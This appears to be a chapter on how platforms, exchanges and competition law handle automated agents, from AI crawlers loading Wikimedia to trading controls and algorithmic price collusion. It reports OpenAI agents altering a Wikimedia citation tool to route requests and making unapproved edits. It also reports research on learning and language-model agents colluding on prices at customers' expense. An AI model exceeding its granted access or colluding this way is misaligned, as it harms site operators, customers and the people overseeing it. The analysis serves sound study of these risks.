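A public website is also a shared computer, but its operator cannot choose its users or their instructions. AI companies collect training material with crawlers, which are programs that go through websites and copy what they find. AI search tools and agents also fetch pages to answer questions. The operator pays for the servers, and other visitors suffer when the servers are overloaded.

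The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other files had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). According to IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?*, bots cause more than 65 percent of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic, nearly double their share of page visits.

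Requests from bots put more load on Wikimedia's main data centres than requests from people, because bots read different pages. In slides prepared for an internet standards meeting, Wikimedia explains that people mostly want popular pages, which regional data centres keep copies of. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which only the main data centres can supply. Counting requests therefore understates the load from crawlers, just as counting packets understated the share of the line that long packets used.

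The load from agents' requests can disrupt a service. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) described millions of automated requests from agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated. The agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from Wikimedia's database of facts. The foundation believes this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing Wikimedia's incident report, states that half of outside queries timed out during the outage and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

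It is uncertain how much of this OpenAI's agents caused. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI is reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but has not independently verified a link to the outage. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), an engineers' ticket from 7 May, describes trouble with the query service in one of the two main data centres. The engineers first blamed a group of crawlers and limited their requests. Fewer queries then timed out, but the servers kept falling further behind on updates. Either the limit came too late to undo the damage or the crawlers were not the only cause.

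Many crawlers could get what they need without straining the servers. The programmer Simon Willison argues that there is no excuse for crawling Wikipedia, because it offers its contents as bulk downloads. This argument is strong against crawling for training data, which rarely has to be current, but weaker against AI search tools, which need constant access to current information, according to IBM's article. Crawler operators can also point out that Wikimedia's content is free to reuse and that its rules allow crawling within limits. Wikimedia does not object to copying as such, so the dispute is mainly about how much the crawlers take and whether they identify themselves.

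### Why voluntary rules stopped working

Website operators have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit, but the file cannot block a crawler that ignores it. Like the promise to cooperate in the exchange of translations and illustrations, the file does not change any payoffs.

Yet many crawlers used to behave well. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that search engines' crawlers made themselves easy to recognise and slowed down when a server returned errors. The search engines also sent visitors back to the sites they had copied. Both sides gained from a continuing relationship, much like players in the repeated games in CoopEval. An AI company that has copied a page may never send the site a visitor, so it has less to lose if the relationship ends.

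Many newer crawlers send requests as fast as they can and pretend to be ordinary web browsers. Wikimedia's slides report that some ignore robots.txt and get around limits on their requests. In response, the foundation has turned to limits that it can enforce. By March 2026, it was blocking or slowing about 25 percent of all automated requests from crawlers that broke its rules, or up to billions of requests a day. (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) reproduces the announcement of a further step, a set of limits on all the interfaces through which programs request data.)

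The 25 percent figure shows that the foundation enforces its rules on a large scale, but not how well this works. It does not measure how much load the blocking saved or how many useful programs the foundation blocked by mistake. It also covers only traffic that the foundation recognised as automated, so it misses bots that pass as people. Heise's *Wikipedia*, an article from the German technology publisher, reports that Wikimedia recorded unusually many human visitors in May and June of one year. After improving its detection, Wikimedia concluded that much of the increase came from bots designed to look human.

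### Limits that depend on identification

Wikimedia's main principle is that the stronger a crawler's identification, the more requests it can make. This gives crawler operators a reason to be recognisable, which neither robots.txt nor an equal limit for everyone would do.

The weak point is the limit for visitors who do not identify themselves. Wikimedia wants people to be able to read without logging in or being tracked, so it has to allow anonymous visitors enough access for normal reading. A crawler can use that access by posing as many different readers. Website operators usually tell visitors apart by their internet addresses, but some companies sell access to people's home and mobile connections, each with its own address. The foundation estimates that these networks include up to hundreds of millions of addresses. If a site allowed 100 requests an hour from each address, a crawler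 with 50,000 addresses could make 5 million requests an hour without exceeding the limit.

Agents may also try to use someone else's identity. The foundation found that OpenAI's agents had changed the settings of a citation tool on its wikis, apparently to fetch material from other websites through it. They also tried and failed to use a public note-taking service the same way. If either attempt had worked, the requests would have reached the other websites from Wikimedia, and any limit those websites imposed in response would have applied to Wikimedia.

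A crawler could prove its identity with a digital signature. Its operator would keep a secret key and publish a matching public one. The crawler would sign each request with the secret key, and the website would use the public key to check who had sent it. Nobody without the secret key could imitate a well-behaved crawler to get its higher limit. But a crawler that signs its requests could still misbehave, and an operator who wants a crawler to pass as human would leave its requests unsigned. Websites would still need a low limit for unsigned traffic, which would pose the same risk to anonymous readers.

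Identification also burdens people who cause no problem. Volunteers run many of the programs that keep Wikipedia in order, including some that look for vandalism. When the foundation announced its new limits, Sohom Datta objected on the developers' mailing list, Wikitech-l (2026), that the limits would slow down volunteers doing essential moderation work. Datta also asked for exact numbers, because the announcement described the limits only as low, medium, high or very high, and volunteers could not tell whether they needed to spend a week adding a new login system to their programs. The foundation offers several ways to get a higher limit, but each takes time that an AI company can spare more easily than a hobbyist can.

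Wikimedia wants AI companies to carry more of this burden. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) quotes Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's head of product and technology, who asks the companies to at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them. Wikipedia already requires operators of programs that edit its pages to disclose them and get the community's approval, but nobody sought approval for the OpenAI agents.

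Crawlers that can't be identified are also hard to penalise afterwards. A website that wants to sue for the cost of an overload has to show whose crawler caused it. The foundation stresses how much effort it took to trace the agents' activity to OpenAI, and it published its findings about five months after the outage. A small website without a security team would probably never find out who was responsible, so most sites have almost no chance of penalising a disguised crawler.

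### Paying for access

An operator can also sell heavy users the capacity they want. Since 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation has run Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service that supplies data in a form easier for machines to use, with technical support and guaranteed availability. Its customers include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Holt (2026), in *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, notes that OpenAI is not a partner.

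A price can limit waste without a fixed quota. If the website charges what each request costs to serve, a crawler's operator will make only requests worth at least that much to it. The operator that values the data most can buy more than an equal share would allow, and the payments can pay for more servers.

A crawler will pay for access only if paying is cheaper than disguising itself. Suppose that disguised crawling costs $2 per thousand attempts and the website charges $3 per thousand pages. If the site blocks none of the disguised requests, disguise is cheaper. If it blocks half of them, the crawler needs two thousand attempts to get a thousand pages, which costs $4, so paying is cheaper. Blocking can therefore be useful even when it is far from complete, provided that there is a legitimate way to get the data that costs less than evasion.

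The price also determines who gets access. A large company can pay for more convenient access, while a researcher or small competitor may depend on what the free limits allow. Wikimedia keeps moderate use free and lets developers of non-commercial tools apply for higher limits. A website less interested in open access might charge everyone or sell exclusive access to one AI company.

Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, accept that charging for heavy traffic makes sense as a way to recover costs, but argue that looking only at costs is too narrow, because AI companies turn volunteers' work into their own products. People who get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot have less reason to visit the site, where they might have corrected an article or donated. Wikipedia could therefore lose contributors even if crawlers stay within every limit and pay for every request.

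## Trading limits, margin and clearing houses in financial markets

Financial exchanges have limited automated users for longer than websites have. Professional trading without algorithms is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market supervisors.

Most trading programs follow fixed rules or narrow statistical models, and they cannot negotiate or read a contract as a language-model agent can. But like language-model agents, they act for different deployers and react to one another faster than a person can step in. Traders owe one another sums of money or numbers of shares, which a computer can check, an advantage that a platform for AI agents may lack.

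### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share trading.

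At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund's selling program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold a position for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. The CFTC and SEC found that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by selling faster, although few new buyers had arrived. By 2:45 p.m., outstanding offers to buy E-Minis had fallen below 1 percent of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then stopped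 trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

By then many market makers in individual shares had withdrawn. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Without them, some orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade, and shares sold for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' 2:40 p.m. prices.

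### Leaving before the others do

The fund's program worked as instructed, but its instructions ignored price and time. The same fund had earlier made a sale of the same size using programs that took both into account, and that sale lasted more than five hours.

The market makers' withdrawal is closer to defection, since leaving protected them but hurt everyone still trading. Suppose two market makers each earn 1 if both stay. If only one stays, it has to buy everything that others are selling and loses 5, while the one that left gets 0. If a market maker thinks the other will stay with probability q, it expects to earn q − 5(1 − q) by staying, which is positive only if q is above 5/6. Since neither gains by leaving if the other stays, they leave because they fear the other will, like the investor in the trust game who holds back.

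Interviews with traders support this only in part. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser, said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that traders stopped trading because they had reached their risk limits or suspected that their price data were wrong. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 percent in one minute and 36 percent in the next, although Berman estimated that $25 million would have bought the shares on sale. The price then rose by more than 25 percent in five minutes. Traders gave up a large profit by staying away, so confusion probably mattered at least as much as calculation.

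Selling first is another way to defect, because early sellers get a better price and leave a lower one for later sellers. Berman found that high-frequency traders became net sellers of shares shortly before 2:45 p.m., as did the market overall. Berman judged that they did not directly cause the wave of selling but sold along with it as prices fell.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) suggests paying traders more for offering to buy and sell in turbulent periods. In the example, a bonus of 2 for staying would lower the required value of q from 5/6 to 1/2. The committee was wary of relying on a duty to stay, because such duties had done little in past crises, when the risks to market makers were too great. It also accepted that no bonus would keep traders in the market in some crises.

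### The malfunction at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through an error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to one of the eight servers that Knight used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician installed new code on the other seven but missed this one, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

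The old function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting the function. As a result, when orders with the reused signal reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders even after the customers' orders were filled. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

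Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to find the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same fault on those servers.

According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost. A penalty cannot deter an accidental error, but it can discourage firms from working without a second check. Knight's own losses were already a strong reason to check, but they did not include the harm to other traders, some of whom got worse prices because Knight's orders had moved the market.

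### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

The SEC already had a rule against such failures. Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of these financial checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

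Such a check removes an action available to the trading program without changing the program's incentives, so it works equally well whether the program is greedy or broken. The rule does change the broker's incentives, because a broker that has to answer for its customers' orders has a reason to screen them. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name without passing through its checks, a practice known as naked access. The capital limit also restricts how large a loss a trader can leave for others to pay.

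Knight had checks at earlier stages, but none that compared the orders leaving its servers with those coming in. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff were supposed to notice a breach on a screen that did not display the limit.

A limit on the size of a single order is also easy to evade by splitting the order. If the limit is 10,000 shares, a program can send 400 orders of 1,000 shares each, and every one will pass. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits both to the original order and to the pieces. It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override. An AI agent with permission to change its own limits could override any of them, so it would have only soft blocks.

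Some firms are still careless despite such rules. After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, European supervisors reviewed firms' checks and found that most firms had them, but the checks were not always robust. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that exempted some types of order, set unreasonable limits or relied on a supplier's checks without understanding them.

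### Price bands and trading halts

Checks on individual firms cannot stop a price fall caused by many orders that are each acceptable. After the flash crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes.

A pause interrupts selling without making it less attractive afterwards. It may still change traders' decisions, because it gives them time to check their data and they can expect others to return at the same time. In the example of the two market makers, this raises q. Berman points out that on 6 May many firms had their own pauses, which began at different times, so the firms still trading faced a market that others had already left.

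The advisory committee saw several drawbacks in the pauses. One mistaken trade could stop the market, the pause did not prevent that trade, and trading stayed closed for five minutes even if buyers returned at once. The committee recommended adding price bands, a system known as limit up-limit down, which allows trades only within a set distance of the average price of the last five minutes. Trading continues if someone is willing to buy inside the band and pauses only if nobody is.

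A price band prevents sales at absurd prices and so protects slow sellers from the worst losses, but sellers still gain by selling earlier within the band. Berman describes bands as treating the symptom and not necessarily the cause.

### When halts backfire

A halt can give traders a new reason to hurry. Suppose a share costs 96 and trading will stop for the day if it falls to 95. A trader expects to get 97 by waiting an hour if the market stays open, but only 93 the next day if it closes. If h is the chance of a closure, waiting is worth

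97(1 − h) + 93h = 97 − 4h

Selling at 96 is therefore better if h is above 1/4. Each sale also brings the price closer to 95 and raises h for everyone else, so traders may sell and cause the closure they fear, even though they would all do better to wait. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that an approaching halt can lead traders to trade earlier, which makes prices more variable and the halt more likely. Evidence from real markets is mixed. In a 2003 study of Taiwan, where the exchange limited how far a share's price could move in a day, Cho and colleagues found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one.

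China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its new rule stopped all share trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day at 7 percent. The market reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of the rule, and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. After the 15-minute pause, sellers knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. Regulators suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January. But shares kept falling later that month, so the rule was not the only cause of the selling.

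On 24 August 2015, trading halts in the US separated prices that normally move together. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of investments that trades like a share. Its price usually stays close to the value of the basket because traders profit from any gap. That morning, many of the shares in these baskets did not start trading on time, so traders could not tell what the baskets were worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Futures were a poor guide too, because the E-Mini had fallen to its own limit before the market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

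The delayed openings cannot explain all the extreme price swings, because InvestmentNews also reports them in a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index, and all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on schedule. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* presents the SEC's research as showing that opening procedures and trading rules were to blame. But Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, describes the same research as purely factual, with little conjecture and no policy recommendations.

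### Cancelling every order at once

Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU must also be able to withdraw every unexecuted order, on every exchange they use, in an emergency. UK law has retained the relevant article, *Kill functionality*. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm may combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all orders immediately.

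Similarly, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), reproduced in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member cannot cancel them itself for technical reasons.

Cancelling orders interrupts a faulty program but leaves its incentives unchanged, and it cannot reverse completed trades. Cancelling Knight's orders would have stopped its losses from growing, but the firm would still have had to sell billions of dollars' worth of shares it did not want. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff might not have known when to cancel the orders.

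Being able to withdraw all orders also makes it easy to abandon a falling market. A market maker that cancels all its offers to buy protects itself but leaves fewer buyers for everyone else, as happened on 6 May. ESMA recommends gradual procedures to limit this risk.

One part of the European article does affect incentives, because it raises the chance of catching misconduct. It requires firms to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader or client, was responsible for each order. Tracing orders across a whole market is harder. Berman's colleagues needed about three months to assemble the share-trading data for 6 May, because every exchange kept its records differently.

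### Clearing houses and margin

Stopping trades does not settle the debts traders already have. Suppose A agrees to buy a barrel of oil from B in three months for 100, and the price falls to 90. A has lost 10 and would avoid that loss by breaking the agreement.

A clearing house takes over this risk by replacing the agreement between A and B with two others. It buys the barrel from B and sells it to A, both for 100, so it is the counterparty to each trader. It breaks even as long as both pay. If A defaults, the clearing house still has to pay B and cover the loss of 10. The clearing house therefore needs to check whether A is reliable, and B no longer has to.

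A clearing house's main protection is margin, which works like the deposits in contracts between agents. If A owes 10 and has posted 4 in margin, defaulting costs it 4 instead of 10, so it gains 6. If A has posted 12 and would forfeit all of it, defaulting costs 2 more than paying. In practice, the clearing house would normally return anything left after covering the loss and its own costs, but A would still gain nothing by defaulting.

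In the deterrence condition, the gain g is 10, the penalty S is the margin, and p is close to 1 because nobody can overlook a missed payment.

Clearing houses also keep g small by collecting losses at least once a day. If the price of oil falls by 2 a day for five days, A pays 2 each evening. It loses 10 in total but could never gain more than 2 by defaulting, so a margin of 4 is enough to deter it.

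Margin requirements can make a falling market worse. After large price movements, clearing houses often demand bigger deposits, and traders without enough cash have to sell assets to pay them. Their sales push prices down further and may lead to new demands. Anyone who expects this has a reason to sell before others do.

Agents on a platform could trade through a clearing house too. It would see all the positions an agent held there, so the agent could not pledge the same deposit to several partners. But daily payments require a daily price, and a half-finished translation, unlike oil, does not have one.

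### The shared default fund

International standards require clearing houses to set margin high enough to cover losses with at least 99 percent confidence. Members also pay into a default fund, which covers larger losses. If a member fails, the clearing house typically uses that member's margin first, then that member's contribution to the fund, then some of its own capital, and only then the other members' contributions.

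Sharing losses gives members a reason to take too much risk. Suppose a riskier position raises a member's expected profit by 1 and the fund's expected losses by 2, and ten members share those losses equally. The member gains 1 and bears 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8, while the other nine lose 1.8 between them. If all ten take the riskier position, each gains 1 but bears 2. This is a social dilemma like the public goods game, except that members take from the fund by adding risk to it.

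Using the defaulter's money first makes each member bear more of its own risk. Putting the clearing house's capital ahead of the other members' contributions gives the clearing house a reason to set margin carefully. Other members can still bear large losses. When the Norwegian power trader Einar Aas defaulted in September 2018, the losses at Nasdaq's clearing house exceeded his deposits by about €114 million. Nasdaq covered €7 million, and the members' default fund paid the remaining €107 million.

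After a default, the clearing house usually auctions the failed member's positions. Every member benefits if somebody bids a good price, because the default fund then loses less, but each would prefer that another member take the risk. To encourage bidding, some clearing houses draw first on the contributions of members that bid badly or not at all.

### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Margin protects against traders that fail to pay, and order limits protect against traders that trade too much, but neither protects against traders that all restrain their trading. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators, each a reinforcement-learning algorithm with private information about an asset's value. Together, the speculators earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication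 or intent to collude.

A speculator with good news about an asset makes money by buying before the price rises, but its own purchases push the price up. If all the informed speculators buy less, the price stays low for longer and they earn more on each unit. Any one of them could then gain by buying more, so holding back is cooperation in a social dilemma. This cooperation comes at the expense of other investors, and it makes prices reflect less of what the speculators know.

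Dou and colleagues found two ways the algorithms sustained collusion. One is a price-trigger strategy, which resembles grim trigger. The algorithms trade cautiously until a price movement suggests that somebody has traded more, then trade aggressively, which removes the gains from cheating. The algorithms used this strategy when there was little random trading to obscure the signal and most other investors did not respond to information.

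Under other conditions, the cause was a flaw in learning that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. The algorithms used Q-learning, as Yang (2025) notes in a discussion of the paper, which means that they kept an estimate of how much each action was worth. For example, suppose an algorithm values bold trading at 3 and cautious trading at 2, and moves an estimate one tenth of the way towards each new result. If bold trading once loses 12 through bad luck, its estimate becomes

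3 + 0.1 × (−12 − 3) = 1.5

If an unlucky result makes an algorithm underestimate the profit from bold trading, it switches to cautious trading. It then rarely trades boldly, so it has few chances to correct the estimate. A lucky result has a less lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps trading boldly and soon corrects the error. If many algorithms share this bias, they all become cautious and profit from one another's caution.

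Detection tests that use an invented rival, like those proposed for pricing agents, might expose a price-trigger strategy, but they would miss over-pruning, where no agent retaliates.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any such agreement. This objection to the word is reasonable and may matter in court, but investors still trade at less accurate prices whatever the behaviour is called. A stronger reservation is that the evidence comes from simulations with a fairly simple learning method, so it does not show how common such behaviour is in real markets.

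### What regulators have said about AI traders

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI traders might collude or manipulate markets without their operators intending or noticing it. The AI traders might also learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Firms that rely on similar models could take similar positions and all sell at once.

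ESMA's 2026 briefing, which is not binding, mostly applies existing rules to AI. A firm remains responsible for an algorithm it bought from someone else, and its compliance staff need to understand in general how the algorithm works. ESMA treats retraining as a change that may require new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year.

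These duties apply to each firm separately. A firm can find an error like Knight's by testing its own algorithm alone, but collusion and mass selling may appear only when several firms' algorithms trade together. To find these problems in advance, a regulator or exchange would have to test the algorithms together in a simulation, and competing firms would have to let it run their programs.

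## Competition law and pricing algorithms

The speculators in Dou and colleagues' simulation made money by all trading cautiously. Shops can also profit, at their customers' expense, by all keeping their prices high. Competition law tries to make this kind of cooperation break down, unlike contracts, mediators and deposits, which help cooperation last.

### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

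Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each makes a profit of €100 a day at a high price. If one charges a cent less, it takes nearly all the customers and makes almost €200 a day until the other responds. The rival then starts a price war in which neither makes any profit, and afterwards both return to the high price. If the rival takes L days to respond and the price war lasts W days, undercutting gains the first station about €100 × L and costs it €100 × W, so it is profitable only if the price war is shorter than the rival's delay.

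If a manager checks a rival's price once a week, the rival can gain €700 by undercutting before the manager notices, and it would take a price war of at least a week to cancel that gain. With a program that checks every ten minutes, the rival would gain only about 70 cents, which ten minutes of price war would cancel.

With more sellers, an undercutter takes customers from all the others. If n stations each make €100 a day and the others take L days to respond, undercutting gains €100 × (n − 1) × L, so the price war has to last n − 1 times as long as the delay to cancel the gain. Eight stations that respond after a week would need a seven-week price war, which helps explain why large cartels tend to fall apart. If they respond after ten minutes, the price war only has to last 70 minutes.

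This works even if the stations never talk to each other, as long as each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price.

### Conditions that help partners and cartels alike

Frequent dealings and visible conduct can support collusion as well as honest cooperation. A translator that wants the next order has a reason to do good work, but frequent dealings also give a petrol station a reason to keep its price up. The visibility that lets an agent avoid partners that cheat also lets a cartel see which member has cut its price. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that Germany, France and Spain introduced rules on disclosing petrol prices, which give pricing software both training data and a perfect view of rivals' prices.

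Trusted commitments, too, can do good or harm. A shop that promises to match any lower price gives its rivals less reason to undercut it, even though the promise looks like a bargain for customers. The rivals know that a lower price will win them few customers.

An operator of a platform for agents therefore cannot limit reliable contracts or public records to honest partners, but it can look at who is making an agreement and who pays for it. The publishers' agents that swap translations for illustrations supply each other with different things, while two stations that agree on a price compete for the same drivers. A platform could refuse contracts in which competing sellers set the price that outsiders pay, and allow the rest. Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as the wholesale discount that Claude Opus 5 offered its competitors in the vending-machine simulation. A ban on price-setting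 contracts would also have no effect on sellers that never sign one.

### Algorithms that learn to retaliate

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn by trial and error to sustain high prices. The programs used Q-learning, the method that Dou and colleagues later used for their speculators. Calvano's programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate and had no instruction to collude.

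A program's estimate of what a price is worth depends on the situation, meaning the prices that all sellers charged recently. After each round it updates one estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the future. The program occasionally tries a random price to test its effect.

The last term lets a program learn to avoid price cuts that provoke retaliation. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each seller makes 100 a round at the high price. Keeping that price forever is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Undercutting earns 200 at once, but if three rounds without profit follow before prices recover, it is worth 200 + 0.9⁴ × 1,000, or about 856. A program that has learned both values will keep its price high.

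Calvano and colleagues' programs usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to the earlier level. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose but was still substantial with three or four.

The punishment helps distinguish collusion from error, because programs can also charge high prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which firms chose quantities. Programs with no memory of past actions could not have punished anyone, yet they held back output even more than programs with memory. Regulators have less reason to worry about this kind of error, because a firm would soon replace software that failed to find the most profitable price.

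The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although their prices began to rise much earlier. If a shop changed its prices once an hour, 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years. Companies could train their programs in a simulation first, but simulated rivals might behave differently from real ones.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record shows which ones bought it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in four pricing habits: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these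 habits changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so Assad and colleagues used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether an individual station would, reasoning that a brand's headquarters may help pay for it. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15 percent.

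The increase appeared only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing algorithms. Clark and Ershov, who took part in the study, put that rise at almost 40 percent compared with places where no station had adopted them. Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this, because it should also help a station without competitors.

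In small markets where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, each station became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting its own price. This finding partly follows from the method, which used reaction speed as one sign of adoption. But the stations did not become more likely to follow price increases, as they would have if they had simply started reacting faster to all price changes. The pattern is consistent with a threat of retaliation, but it could also come from simple price matching. The data do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier's software.

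### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for its next decision. It was not told that its rival was a computer.

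The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One also warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the other encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more of the product. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but were much higher with the warning, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Agents that were not given the reminder about sales also said, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the reminder did not supply missing knowledge.

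To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for mentions of price wars. They found 239 among 88,419 sentences, 221 of them closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. So few mentions would be weak evidence alone. The researchers then returned to early rounds of the finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. When the agent chose again, it set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, though other considerations probably mattered in most rounds.

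The main results also held with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing agents. Neither set of instructions suggested collusion, and a regulator could hardly forbid a company from asking for long-run profit. In the market-division experiment in *Institutional AI*, even an explicit ban in the instructions had little effect on most models.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pricing game with three to eight agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

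When the agents had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed hard, and Anthropic does not give the prices, which would help show whether they were above the competitive level. That can't be assumed, because larger groups of agents barely raised prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

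Anthropic links the collusion to the tendency of agents running on the same model to act alike. This tendency can also undermine cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where its agents could communicate, they all chose the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their earnings.

### The agreement that the law requires

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but a gas station may legally match a rival's price as long as it decides to do so on its own. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software independently does not break competition law, even if prices rise as a result. Authorities look for communication between firms because they cannot see what rule a human manager follows in setting prices.

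Existing law covers firms that agree on a price and use software to carry out the agreement. If competing firms all buy from one supplier that collects their data and recommends prices, the supplier may act as the hub of a cartel whose members never meet. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment are the hardest case for the law because they only watched each other's prices.

Some economists suggest that the law should prohibit pricing rules that sustain collusion, such as retaliating against price cuts. Clark and Ershov point out that such a ban is easier to apply to software, because its rules are written in its code. This is true of conventional programs, but nobody writes down how a language model will respond to a price cut, so regulators would have to test its behaviour instead. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, expects companies to understand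 their pricing technology and rejects "the model did it" as compliance.

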